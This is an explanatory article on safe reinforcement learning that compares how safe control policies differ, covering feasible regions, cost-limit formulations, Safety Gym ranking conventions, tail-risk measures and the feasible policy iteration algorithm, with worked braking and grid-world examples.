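# Criteria for choosing among safe policies in reinforcement learning

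## Why policies that are all safe still differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to control something, such as a robot or a vehicle. At each moment the system is in some state, for example the position and speed of a car. The program chooses an action, such as how hard to brake, the system moves to a new state, and the program receives a number called the reward. The program learns a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. Engineers usually judge a policy by its return, the sum of the rewards it collects. Later rewards normally count for less, so a reward t steps ahead has the weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number a little below one.

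Safe reinforcement learning adds a requirement that a policy must meet regardless of its return, such as a car not hitting anything or a drone staying out of a restricted zone. Training rarely leads to exactly one policy that meets it. Different algorithms, reward weights and random seeds lead to different policies, and several of them may pass the same safety test. Knowing that these policies are safe is not enough to choose among them, because two safe policies can differ in the states from which they are safe, how close they come to failure, how much return they achieve and how much of their safety anyone can prove.

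### Allowed states and doomed states

A common illustration is a car driving straight at a wall. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses it in a tutorial on mechanisms that override a controller when it is about to do something unsafe. The state consists of the car's speed v and its distance d to the wall. Failure states are those that break the safety constraint, here those with d below zero, and all other states are allowed. Papers often write the constraint with a function h, so that a state x is allowed when h(x) ≤ 0. For the car, h is −d.

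An allowed state is acceptable now, whatever happens next. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v then takes at least v²/10 metres, or 10 metres at 10 m/s. If the car is moving at that speed 8 metres from the wall, its state is still allowed because it has not hit anything, but no policy can prevent a collision. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues call such states inevitable collision states. In their aircraft example, a wingman must keep 30 metres from the lead aircraft, but may be just outside that distance and closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time. Both situations arise because the controls have limited force and the system carries momentum.

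Ruling out actions that lead straight into failure is not enough to make a policy safe. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car following another under a rule that requires a positive gap only at the next time step. The car can obey the rule at high speed for a while, but then it reaches a state in which every action breaks the rule. In their braking simulation, which used steps of 0.1 seconds, a controller that planned ahead but checked the constraint over only a few steps crashed from some states in which full braking would have saved the car. When the controller checked ten steps ahead, it stayed safe from almost every state where safety was possible.

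The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which that policy never reaches a failure state. For a policy π that moves the system from x to f(x, π(x)), a starting state x₀ belongs to this region if h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every later step t. The maximum feasible region is the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. For the car, it contains every state with d ≥ v²/10. Each policy's feasible region lies inside the maximum feasible region, which lies inside the set of allowed states. The doomed states are the allowed states outside the maximum feasible region.

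The gap between a policy's feasible region and the maximum depends on the policy, and its causes include too little training and an overly cautious training rule. In the braking task of Yang and colleagues, the policy's region was small after 10 training iterations and close to the maximum after 10,000. They also tried rules of the form d ≥ kv² for a car that can brake at 10 m/s². With k = 0.05, the rule matches the physical stopping distance, which is 5 metres from 10 m/s. With k = 0.5, it requires 50 metres, so the feasible region shrinks and the car starts to brake at once when it could have kept its speed for some time.

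In the second result, the region contains the states from which the controller can keep to the rule, but a car that breaks an overly strict rule may still stop in time. In a companion task in which a unicycle steers round an obstacle, Yang and colleagues saw trajectories that began outside the computed region and still avoided the obstacle. A proof can also identify only part of the safe region. For a damped mass on a spring, Hobbs and colleagues derive an ellipse of states that the system provably never leaves, but it is not the largest safe region under the same controller. A small reported region may therefore result from a cautious policy, a strict rule or a weak proof.

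### What papers call the "safe set"

The original papers use "safe set" for several of these sets. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) use it for the allowed states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these states the "safe region".

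Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" only for a set of allowed states that the system, under a given controller, never leaves once it is inside. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant, and the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) uses "safe set" the same way. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses "largest safe set" for the maximum feasible region, which it also calls the viability kernel. Other work calls it the maximal control-invariant set.

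The term "feasible region" is used almost as inconsistently. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the feasible region of a policy as above, but also uses "feasible region" on its own for any set of states from which some policy can avoid failure. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses it for any set of allowed states within which suitable actions can keep the system. The 2024 tutorial criticizes the field's inconsistent terminology but also introduces new terms, including "endlessly feasible region".

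A car at 10 m/s and 8 metres from the wall is inside the safe set as Hao and colleagues define it, but outside any safe set as Hobbs and colleagues define it. So a report that a policy "stayed in the safe set" during a test may mean either that the car had not crashed by the end of the test or that it never would.

### Three meanings of a safe policy

So far the car has behaved predictably. With wind, sensor noise or a policy that picks its actions partly at random, the same start can end well on one run and badly on the next, and a safety requirement has to say what it tolerates. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven common formulations. Three meanings are enough for most purposes:

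- No failure at any step. With probability one, every state the policy visits is an allowed state: P(h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for all t) = 1.
- Expected cost under a limit. Each step has a cost c, for instance 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The discounted sum of costs, averaged over runs, must not exceed a limit L: E[Σ γᵗ c(xₜ, aₜ)] ≤ L, where aₜ is the action at step t.
- Failure probability under a limit. The chance that a run contains any failure at all must not exceed δ: P(some xₜ is a failure state) ≤ δ.

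A limit on expected cost is among the most popular safety constraints, largely because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so a training algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and optimise the result with ordinary methods. Many well-known algorithms use this formulation.

*SteinGate* (2026) objects that when a safety constraint applies to an average, a policy can meet the limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adds that because the constraint pools all starting states and trajectories, even the best policy under it may break the safety condition on individual trajectories.

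A policy can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another. In an invented example, two robots operate in runs of 100 steps and incur a cost of 1, without discounting, for each step spent in a forbidden zone. Robot X enters the edge of the zone for one step in every run. Robot Y stays out of the zone in 99 of 100 runs and spends the whole of the remaining run inside it. Both have an expected cost of 1 per run, so both satisfy a cost limit of 1. Only Y satisfies a failure-probability limit of 5%, because it fails in 1% of runs while X fails in all of them. If the cost limit drops to 0.5, both robots violate it, although Y is still well within the 5% limit. Neither robot satisfies a requirement of no failure at any step.

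The probability of at least one failure is never larger than the expected number of failed steps, so if that expected number is at most 0.05, the failure probability is at most 5%. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a cost limit can serve as a cautious substitute for a probability limit. The substitute may reject acceptable policies, as it would reject Y. Mestres and colleagues likewise note that a suitable choice of cost can enforce a probability limit, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. The two limits do agree when set to zero, because if costs cannot be negative and the expected cost must be zero, the probability that any step incurs a cost must also be zero.

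The phrase "with high probability" is another source of confusion. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety as a limit on expected cost, which explicitly does not guarantee that each trajectory is safe. Its safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of the learning process, every policy selected during learning meets this limit. This probability is not the chance that a given run is free of failures.

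According to Wachi and colleagues, requirements that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward than requirements on averages, and the choice between them should depend on how much safety the application needs. It makes sense to compare policies that are "all safe" only if they meet the same requirement. Nothing is random for the braking car, so that requirement can be the strictest one, which is no failure at any step.

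### Three ways to brake

Suppose the car can start at any speed from 0 to 10 m/s and any distance from 0 to 20 metres from the wall. Its brakes can still decelerate it by at most 5 m/s², and it counts as safe if it stops without passing the wall. Three policies brake immediately, but not equally hard.

Under policy A, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and stops from a speed of v m/s in v²/10 metres. Under policy B, it brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops in v²/5 metres. Under policy C, it brakes at 5 m/s² while it is faster than 5 m/s and at 1.25 m/s² below that speed. From 5 m/s or less, C stops the car in v²/2.5 metres. From a higher speed, the car takes (v² − 25)/10 metres to slow to 5 m/s and another 10 metres to stop, a total of v²/10 + 7.5 metres.

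The starting states form a rectangle with speed along one side and distance along the other, and its area is 10 × 20 = 200. A policy fails from the states below its stopping-distance curve. For A, the area below the curve is the integral of v²/10 from 0 to 10, or 33.3, so its feasible region covers the other 166.7, or 83.3% of the rectangle. For B and C, the areas below the curves are 66.7 and 83.3, so their feasible regions cover 66.7% and 58.3%.

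| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² above 5 m/s, 1.25 m/s² below |
| Start at 10 m/s, 18 m away | stops after 10 m | hits the wall (needs 20 m) | stops after 17.5 m |
| Start at 5 m/s, 7 m away | stops after 2.5 m | stops after 5 m | hits the wall (needs 10 m) |
| Coverage, whole rectangle | 83.3% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Coverage, starts at 9 to 10 m/s only | 54.8% | 9.7% | 17.3% |
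| Coverage, starts at up to 4 m/s and at least 10 m away | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One way to compare the regions is by inclusion. A stops in time wherever B or C does, so its region contains both of theirs, and no choice of starting states can make B or C safe more often than A. Inclusion cannot rank B against C, because each stops in time from some states where the other does not. For example, C stops from 10 m/s and 18 metres, and B stops from 5 m/s and 7 metres. B needs less road than C below about 8.7 m/s, where their curves cross, and more above it.

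The other way to compare feasible regions is by coverage, the share of a reference set of states that a policy's region contains. Coverage ranks any two policies unless they tie. Over the whole rectangle, A ranks first, B second and C third. But this ranking counts every combination of speed and distance equally, which is a judgment about how the car will be used. If the car always arrives at 9 to 10 m/s, C covers 17.3% of the starts and B only 9.7%, so C ranks above B.

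Some changes of reference set don't affect the ranking of policies. The rectangle includes states from which no policy can stay safe, and these can reasonably be left out. With brakes limited to 5 m/s², A's region is the whole maximum feasible region, so A scores 100% against that region, B 80% and C 70%. Every score rises by the same factor, so the order stays the same. However, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, and 80% coverage in one paper may describe a worse policy than 70% in another that uses a different reference set.

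Whether all three policies are safe depends on which starting states are considered. Massiani and colleagues distinguish a controller that is safe for one point from one that is safe without qualification, which must avoid failure from every state in the maximum feasible region. Only A meets the stricter definition. Hao and colleagues call a policy feasible if its feasible region is not empty. A policy that never brakes would qualify, because it avoids failure when the car starts out parked. In practical usage, which falls between these two definitions, a policy is safe if it avoids failure from the starting states it will encounter.

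Yang and colleagues (2023) still give a good argument for preferring A. They put the largest feasible region first because that region is where a policy can work safely, and a larger one may also leave room for higher reward. But if the car always starts at 4 m/s or less and at least 10 metres from the wall, all three policies cover 100% of the starts, and the car will not visit the extra states in A's region. From 4 m/s and 10 metres, A stops with 8.4 metres to spare and C with 3.6, but C brakes only a quarter as hard. A passenger might well prefer C, though an engineer who doubts the brakes would not.

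Policies that tie on a safety test can still differ in cost. Hao and colleagues trained five algorithms on an emergency-braking task and tested each resulting policy from the same 15 starting states. Three policies each failed to stop in time from at least one state. The other two were safe from all 15: one from the team's own method and one from constrained policy optimization, an established algorithm. The task also had a cost, made up of braking effort, speed and changes in acceleration. On average, the new method's policy exceeded the lowest achievable cost by 1.05%, and the established algorithm's policy exceeded it by 39.44%. However, 15 starting states are a small sample of the possible speeds and distances, and testing more might have shown a difference in safety as well.

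## Ranking policies by reward and cost in the Safety Gym benchmark

The usual way to choose among policies is to set a limit on cost, discard every policy that exceeds it and keep the one with the highest return. Researchers state this problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. The constrained version adds the limit L on expected cost. Let J_r(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and J_c(π) its expected total cost over an episode, which is one run of the task. The problem is then:

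maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ L.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formulation for safe learning in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They argued that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost does not make the system usefully safer. If the cost limit is set at that point, it is reasonable to treat all policies below it as equally safe and rank them by return.

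### Turning the limit into a penalty

Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the return, which gives training a single number to maximize:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − L).

The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase return − λ(cost − L), where L is the cost limit and λ is a Lagrange multiplier that is never negative. It also raises λ while the cost is above L and lowers it while the cost is below. Formally, it looks for the policy that maximizes the lowest value this expression can take over all allowed λ. That value has no lower bound if the policy is over the limit, because increasing λ keeps reducing it. If the policy is under the limit, the lowest value occurs at λ = 0 and equals the return. The solution is therefore the same as that of the original problem, which is to maximize return while keeping cost within L.

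OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, reckless driving may be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's collisions fall to that rate.

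An invented example shows why a fixed penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a robot can take a direct route (return 20, cost 60), take a detour (return 12, cost 24) or barely move (return 4, cost 5), and the cost limit is 25. The detour is the right choice because it has the highest return within the limit, but it has the highest penalized score (return minus λ times cost) only if λ is between about 0.22 and 0.42. The direct route scores highest below that range, and barely moving scores highest above it. A designer would not know this range before training.

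Adjusting λ automatically can make the policy alternate between the two routes. In the example, λ rises while the robot takes the direct route, and once it passes 0.22 the detour becomes the better choice. The cost is then slightly under the limit, so λ drifts down until the direct route is better again. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports such swings in training, with costs often far above or far below the limit. A variant that adjusts λ with a PID controller, a standard feedback mechanism that also reacts to the trend of the error, spent less time far above the limit.

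### What Safety Gym measures

Safety Gym is a set of simulated environments that Ray and colleagues built to compare algorithms on this problem. Its robots are Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons, or push a box to a target. The surroundings contain hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles give 18 constrained environments. The simulator randomly rearranges the layout before every episode.

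A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so brushing a vase counts as much as standing in a hazard zone. The episode continues after an unsafe step. The benchmark leaves the cost limit to the designer. Ray and colleagues set it at 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps on average.

Ray and colleagues report the average return per episode, the average cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. They rank any agent that meets the cost limit above any agent that exceeds it. Between two agents that meet the limit after equally long training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. If one agent has both a higher return and a higher cost rate, they rank neither above the other. They add that other rules may suit other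 situations.

The main comparison covered proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), two standard algorithms that ignore cost, and a Lagrangian version of each. It also included constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1. "Excess cost" is how far the final cost per episode exceeds the limit.

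| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Ray and colleagues count a policy as meeting the cost limit if its excess cost is close to zero. By that standard, the two Lagrangian methods beat CPO, although CPO earned more than twice their return. Neither Lagrangian method beats the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian kept its excess cost to 0.021 but earned a return of 0.0. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from three random seeds and hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warned against reading them as the best each algorithm could do.

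The cost rate matters if the robot trains in the real world, where each unsafe step can do harm. But it describes the training run rather than the resulting policy, so someone choosing among finished policies trained in simulation has little reason to count it. Without it, the rule selects the policy with the highest return among those under the cost limit.

### How later benchmarks rank agents

Most later work uses that simpler rule. Safety-Gymnasium, the main successor, extends the original with more robots and tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. In its results, Ji and colleagues mark the policy with the highest reward within the cost limit as optimal. On the velocity tasks, where a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO.

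*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) compares eight algorithms on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. An algorithm "wins" a task if it has the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. The paper also reports the share of tasks on which each algorithm stayed below that limit, which ranks them differently. P3O, which gradually increases its cost penalty, won 8 of the 24 tasks and stayed below the limit on 71% of them. PPO-Lagrangian won only 2 but stayed below the limit on 96%. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, also won 2, and on some tasks the limit was loose enough for PPO to meet it anyway.

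Tomilin and colleagues report violations during training separately. P3O, which won the most tasks, had the most of these violations on nearly every task at the easiest level. They also measured how much results vary between training runs. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score with three seeds, and 22% with five. Small differences in the 2019 results, which used three seeds, may therefore be noise.

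Work from November 2026 follows the same pattern. *SGPC* (2026) uses a default cost limit of 25, with stricter limits of 15 and 5, and averages over 500 test episodes from five training runs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the standard protocol for policies trained on recorded data, which counts a policy as safe if its average cost is no more than the limit. It uses limits of 5 or 10 and runs 20 test episodes for each of three training runs. According to the paper, passing this test does not mean satisfying the constraint in every state.

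### Why the choice moves toward the limit

Under this rule, with a cost limit of 25, a cost of 24 is as good as a cost of 0. Taking risks often earns reward, so the policy with the highest return will often use most of the allowed cost. On a task where a four-legged robot must keep to a speed limit, Tomilin and colleagues trained one Lagrangian method that ended with a cost of 0.4, and another that used most of the limit of 25 but ranks higher because it earned more reward. The gain in reward can also be tiny. On one navigation task in the results of Ji and colleagues, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first with a reward of 0.72 at 91% of the cost limit, while a rival algorithm scored 0.71 at 82%.

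The limit has a similar effect during training. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) trained existing algorithms with limits of 0 and 15. Raising the limit to 15 made the algorithms much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially increasing reward. On the harder tasks, it increased reward modestly and clearly reduced safety.

Whether a positive cost limit is appropriate depends on what the cost represents. Wagner and colleagues accept one for things like wear or energy use, where a robot may as well use its full allowance. They reject it where any cost means a catastrophe, such as a collision with a person. The saturation argument of Ray and colleagues also holds only if the limit marks a real threshold of harm. A limit of 25 has become conventional across very different tasks, but nothing suggests that harm levels off at 25 unsafe steps in all of them.

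Measurement error makes the problem worse. A policy with a true average cost of 26 can easily average 24 in a test, so a rule that favours policies close to the limit will sometimes select one that exceeds it.

### What an average leaves out

As robots X and Y showed, policies with the same average cost can fail in very different ways. The rule may then select the one with rare but severe failures, as it does with these two invented policies for a Safety Gym robot, again with a limit of 25:

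| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 20 in every episode | 400 in 5% of episodes, none in the rest |
| Average cost | 20 | 20 |
| Return | 15 | 16 |
| Average cost in the worst 10% of episodes | 20 | 200 |
| Episodes with no unsafe step | 0% | 95% |

Both policies have an average cost below the limit, so Q ranks higher because it has the higher return. A Lagrangian method would not distinguish them on safety either, because its multiplier λ is adjusted using only the average cost.

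Real policies show the same pattern. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran trained policies for 100 episodes each and measured the average cost of the worst ten, called the conditional value at risk. On a box-pushing task, their own method had an average cost of 20 and a worst-10% cost of 204, almost the same as Q. On a goal-reaching task, CPO had an average cost of 19 and a worst-10% cost of 139. Three other algorithms had about nine times CPO's return on that task, but their average costs of 47 to 52 exceeded even the limit on average cost. Two of the three were Lagrangian methods, so training with a multiplier does not guarantee that the finished policy meets the limit.

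Wagner and colleagues use a different measure, the share of episodes with no unsafe step. For PPO-Lagrangian on a hopping task, the average cost was only 2.9, yet just 58% of episodes were free of violations. P is far better than Q by worst-10% cost but far worse by the share of episodes without violations. Which is preferable depends on whether any contact causes harm, as with a live wire, or harm builds up over time, as with heat or radiation.

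Averages over a small test are also unreliable when failures are rare. In 20 episodes, Q has a 36% chance of never failing, which gives an apparent cost of zero. It has a 38% chance of failing once, which gives the true average of 20, and a 26% chance of failing at least twice, which puts the measured average over the limit. Even 100 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.

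Running more episodes does not show how a policy behaves from starting states that the test never includes. In the braking example, a test with only slow, distant starts would show no difference in safety between the three policies. Safety Gym's random layouts reduce this problem but still come from one fixed distribution. The formal definition in *CRAX* requires a policy to meet the cost limit from every state, while the reported figure is an average over 128 test episodes. A policy can pass that test and still be unsafe from particular states, and formal verification has found such failures in robot navigation networks that looked safe in trials.

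### A rule that needs only trial runs

The main defence of the rule is that anyone who can run a policy and record its rewards and costs can apply it, without equations for the system or access to the inside of the network. A short calculation gives the whole feasible region for a car braking in a straight line, but no such formula exists for a four-legged robot among randomly placed obstacles and moving objects. Wagner and colleagues note that methods which block unsafe actions typically need an accurate model of the system and can require a lot of computation. Their tasks involve up to 88 input values, far too many to check on a grid.

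This is a good reason to judge policies by trial runs, but not by the average alone. The same recordings also give the worst-10% cost and the share of clean episodes. However, a stricter test may leave no policy to choose. None of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested on navigation tasks had a worst-10% cost of 25 or less. When they trained with stronger penalties on the goal-reaching task, return fell toward zero while the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130. On running and walking tasks, several methods passed with high returns. These estimates are rough, since each uses only ten bad episodes and most results come from three training runs. But where some candidates do pass, checking the worst episodes before comparing returns would reject a policy like Q without requiring more trials.

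## Putting the largest safe region before reward

In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed feasible policy iteration, an algorithm that puts the set of states a policy can handle safely ahead of reward. The policy must meet the strictest safety requirement, no failure at any step, from every state where any policy could. A limit on average cost does not determine which starting states a policy can handle.

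Let X^π be the feasible region of a policy π, X* the maximum feasible region, and V^π(x) the return that π collects from state x. The rule has two parts:

1. Keep only the policies with X^π = X*.
2. Among those, choose the one with the highest V^π(x) in every state x of X*.

With finitely many states and actions, there is always a single policy that satisfies the second part by being best from every state at once. A policy passes the first part exactly when it never leaves X* from inside it, so we can enforce that part by forbidding all actions that lead out of X*. This leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and a finite one always has a policy that is best from every state.

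Of the three braking policies, only A passes the first part of the rule. The rule still might not select A, because other policies have the same safe region. For example, policy D brakes at v²/(2d), the constant rate that stops the car exactly at the wall. This rate is at most 5 m/s² whenever d ≥ v²/10, so D is safe wherever A is. From 4 m/s and 10 metres, D brakes at 0.8 m/s², which is gentler than C's 1.25 m/s². A passenger who likes gentle braking therefore has no reason to accept C's smaller region. However, D always stops with no distance to spare, and the rule does not take safety margins into account.

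### Feasibility functions

Nobody can check infinitely many future steps one by one. Yang and colleagues instead use a feasibility function F^π, which is zero or less in the states of X^π and positive everywhere else. It must also be possible to compute it by repeated updates. Let c(x) be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The paper gives two examples:

- The cost value function is the discounted number of failed steps, F(x₀) = Σ γᵗ c(xₜ).
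- The constraint decay function is F(x₀) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first failure. If the policy never fails, N is infinite and F is 0.

The doomed car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 8 metres from the wall, with steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99. Under full braking it first fails at step 12, so the constraint decay function is 0.99¹², or about 0.89. If the simulation lets the car come to rest beyond the wall, every later step also has a cost of 1, and the cost value function is about 89. If something pulled the car back after one failed step, the cost value function would drop to 0.89, but the constraint decay function would stay the same.

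The cost value function satisfies F(x) = c(x) + γF(x′), where x′ is the state that follows x, and the constraint decay function satisfies F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF(x′). A computer can find either function by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of its equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In exact calculations, both functions give the same feasible region and the same final policy inside it, because these depend only on where the function is zero.

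### One round of the algorithm

Each round of feasible policy iteration has three steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy by computing V^π in every state.
2. Identify its feasible region by computing F^π.
3. Improve the policy. Inside the region, choose the action with the highest reward plus discounted future value, but only among actions that keep the system in the region. Outside it, choose the action that lowers the feasibility function most.

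An invented example shows how the steps interact. A robot stands in a row of four cells, with a pit to the left of cell 1. It can move left, move right or stay, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in cell 2. The discount factor is 0.9. Under the starting policy, the robot moves left from cells 1, 2 and 3 and stays in cell 4.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
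| Starting policy | left | left | left | stay |
| Its constraint decay function | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Policy after round 1 | right | right | right | stay |
| Policy after round 2 | right | stay | left | stay |
| Policy after round 3 | right | stay | left | left |
| Final value | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

The feasible region starts as cell 4 alone. In round 1 the robot learns to move away from the pit in the other cells, because the function is lower further right, and the region grows to all four cells. The robot must still stay in cell 4 during this round, since any move would leave the old region. Once the region covers the whole row, the robot can pursue reward, and by round 3 it walks from cell 4 to cell 2 and stays there.

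### Why the region never shrinks

The proof relies on updates preserving order, meaning that if one function is no larger than another in every state, it is still no larger after both are updated. Let F be the old policy's feasibility function. The improvement step picks actions so that updating F once under the new policy does not raise it in any state. Because updates preserve order, further updates cannot raise it either. These updates converge to the new policy's feasibility function, which is therefore no higher than F in any state. A state where F was zero keeps the value zero, so it stays in the region. The same argument with the direction reversed shows that the return does not decrease in any state of the old region.

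Convergence is geometric, so after k rounds the largest gap between F and its lowest attainable value is at most γᵏ times the original gap. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the gap to less than a tenth of its original size. For the constraint decay function, this also limits how long the region can remain too small. In a system with n states, a policy that fails from a given state does so in fewer than n steps, so its constraint decay function at that state is at least γⁿ⁻¹. After n rounds, the bound on the gap is below γⁿ⁻¹, so the region must equal X*.

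The guarantee for return is weaker at first because it covers only the best return available without leaving the starting policy's region. But any later policy can serve as the new starting point, so the target rises as the region grows.

### Why the largest region costs no reward

Requiring the largest region does not lower the return. Yang and colleagues prove a lemma that if one region contains another, an improvement step within the larger region gives at least as high a value in every state of the smaller one.

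The best policy with the largest feasible region, X*, earns at least as much as any other safe policy from every state where that other policy is safe. This is because a new policy can copy the other policy's actions throughout that policy's feasible region and follow a policy with the maximum region in the rest of X*. The combined policy is safe from all of X*, and inside the smaller region it earns exactly what the copied policy did. The best policy with the largest region may earn more, because it can use more states. In the example, a robot confined to cell 4 earns nothing, while a robot free to use the whole row earns 8.1 from the same cell.

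The comparison covers only policies that never fail, so a policy that may sometimes fail can still earn more reward. The argument holds only if the policy stores a separate action for each state, the feasibility function is correct and the dynamics are deterministic. Neural networks break the first two conditions, and many real environments break the third.

### Results on four control tasks

For tasks with continuous states, Yang and colleagues combine their method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains neural networks. In the combined method, FPI-SAC, one network estimates the constraint decay function of the state that follows an action. A network cannot be expected to output exactly zero, so they count an estimate below 0.1 as safe. Inside this learned region, the training objective favors higher return and includes a penalty that rises steeply as the estimate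 approaches 0.1. Outside it, training only lowers the estimate.

The threshold of 0.1 is set by hand. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, γᴺ drops below 0.1 once N reaches 230, so even a perfect network would count a state as safe if the first failure were 230 steps away. Yang and colleagues argue that the approximation is valid when surviving some finite number of steps is enough to survive forever. That is plausible for a braking car, which either hits the wall within seconds or stops, but it would be wrong for a robot whose battery runs out after 300 steps.

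The four tasks were following another car at a suitable distance, keeping a car in its lane, swinging up a pendulum within angle limits, and flying a simulated quadrotor in a circle within height limits. Yang and colleagues laid a grid over the maximum feasible region, the set of all states from which safety is possible, and ran one episode from each grid point. The share of episodes that failed thus estimates how much of that region is missing from the policy's own feasible region.

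They compared returns against model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the system to plan ahead at every step. With a long enough planning horizon, MPC performs nearly as well as the best safe controller. A return score of 0 matches MPC, and −1 matches a policy that acts at random. Each entry below gives the share of failed episodes and then the return score, averaged over three training runs. SAC-CBF uses a hand-designed barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of safety.

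| | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI-SAC | 0% / −0.01 | 0% / −0.25 | 0% / −0.10 | 0% / −0.03 |
| CPO | 4.2% / 0.17 | 100% / −17.56 | 0% / −0.04 | 0% / −0.06 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0% / −0.20 | 0% / −0.22 | 0% / −0.59 | 8.9% / −5.81 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8% / −1.54 | 8.7% / −0.36 | 2.9% / −0.62 | 100% / −94.34 |
| SAC-CBF | 4.2% / −0.07 | 0% / −3.84 | 8.7% / −1.34 | 31.1% / −28.43 |
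| MPC without constraints | 20.8% / 0.49 | 43.5% / 0.17 | 17.4% / 1.14 | 100% / 0.03 |

FPI-SAC is the only learned controller with no failures on any task. CPO did well on the pendulum and the quadrotor but failed from every start in lane keeping. The last row shows how much the safety constraint reduces reward. On the pendulum, ignoring the constraint more than doubled the gain over a random policy.

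FPI-SAC does not always get the highest return among policies without failures. SAC-Lagrangian scores slightly higher on lane keeping, although the difference of 0.03 is well within the variation between runs. On the pendulum, CPO scores −0.04 and FPI-SAC scores −0.10, and scores vary by only 0.01 to 0.02 between runs. Since both policies appear to have the largest safe region, the rule would select CPO's policy. The theory guarantees the highest return for the exact algorithm but not for this neural network version.

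The grids also seem to have been small. The failure rates are multiples of 1/24, 1/23 or 1/15 once averaged over three runs, which suggests about 15 to 24 starts per task. A zero in the table means the policy was safe from the starting points tested, but the tests could have missed a narrow strip of unsafe states between them.

Two further sets of tests compared the algorithms during training. On four small grid worlds, where lookup tables are exact, the method quickly reached zero violations and the best return, while a Lagrangian method was slower and oscillated. On four Safety Gym navigation tasks, Yang and colleagues report that the method had near-zero violations and returns at least comparable to those of the other algorithms. They claim strict safety only for the simpler tasks.

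### Reward and safety in the same network

A tabular policy can change its action in one state without affecting its actions in others, but a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update that raises return in one part of the region can make the policy unsafe in another. The network may also be unable to represent the combined policy that the lemma depends on. A feasibility function reduces infinitely many time steps to one condition per state, but, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* points out, a continuous system still has infinitely many states.

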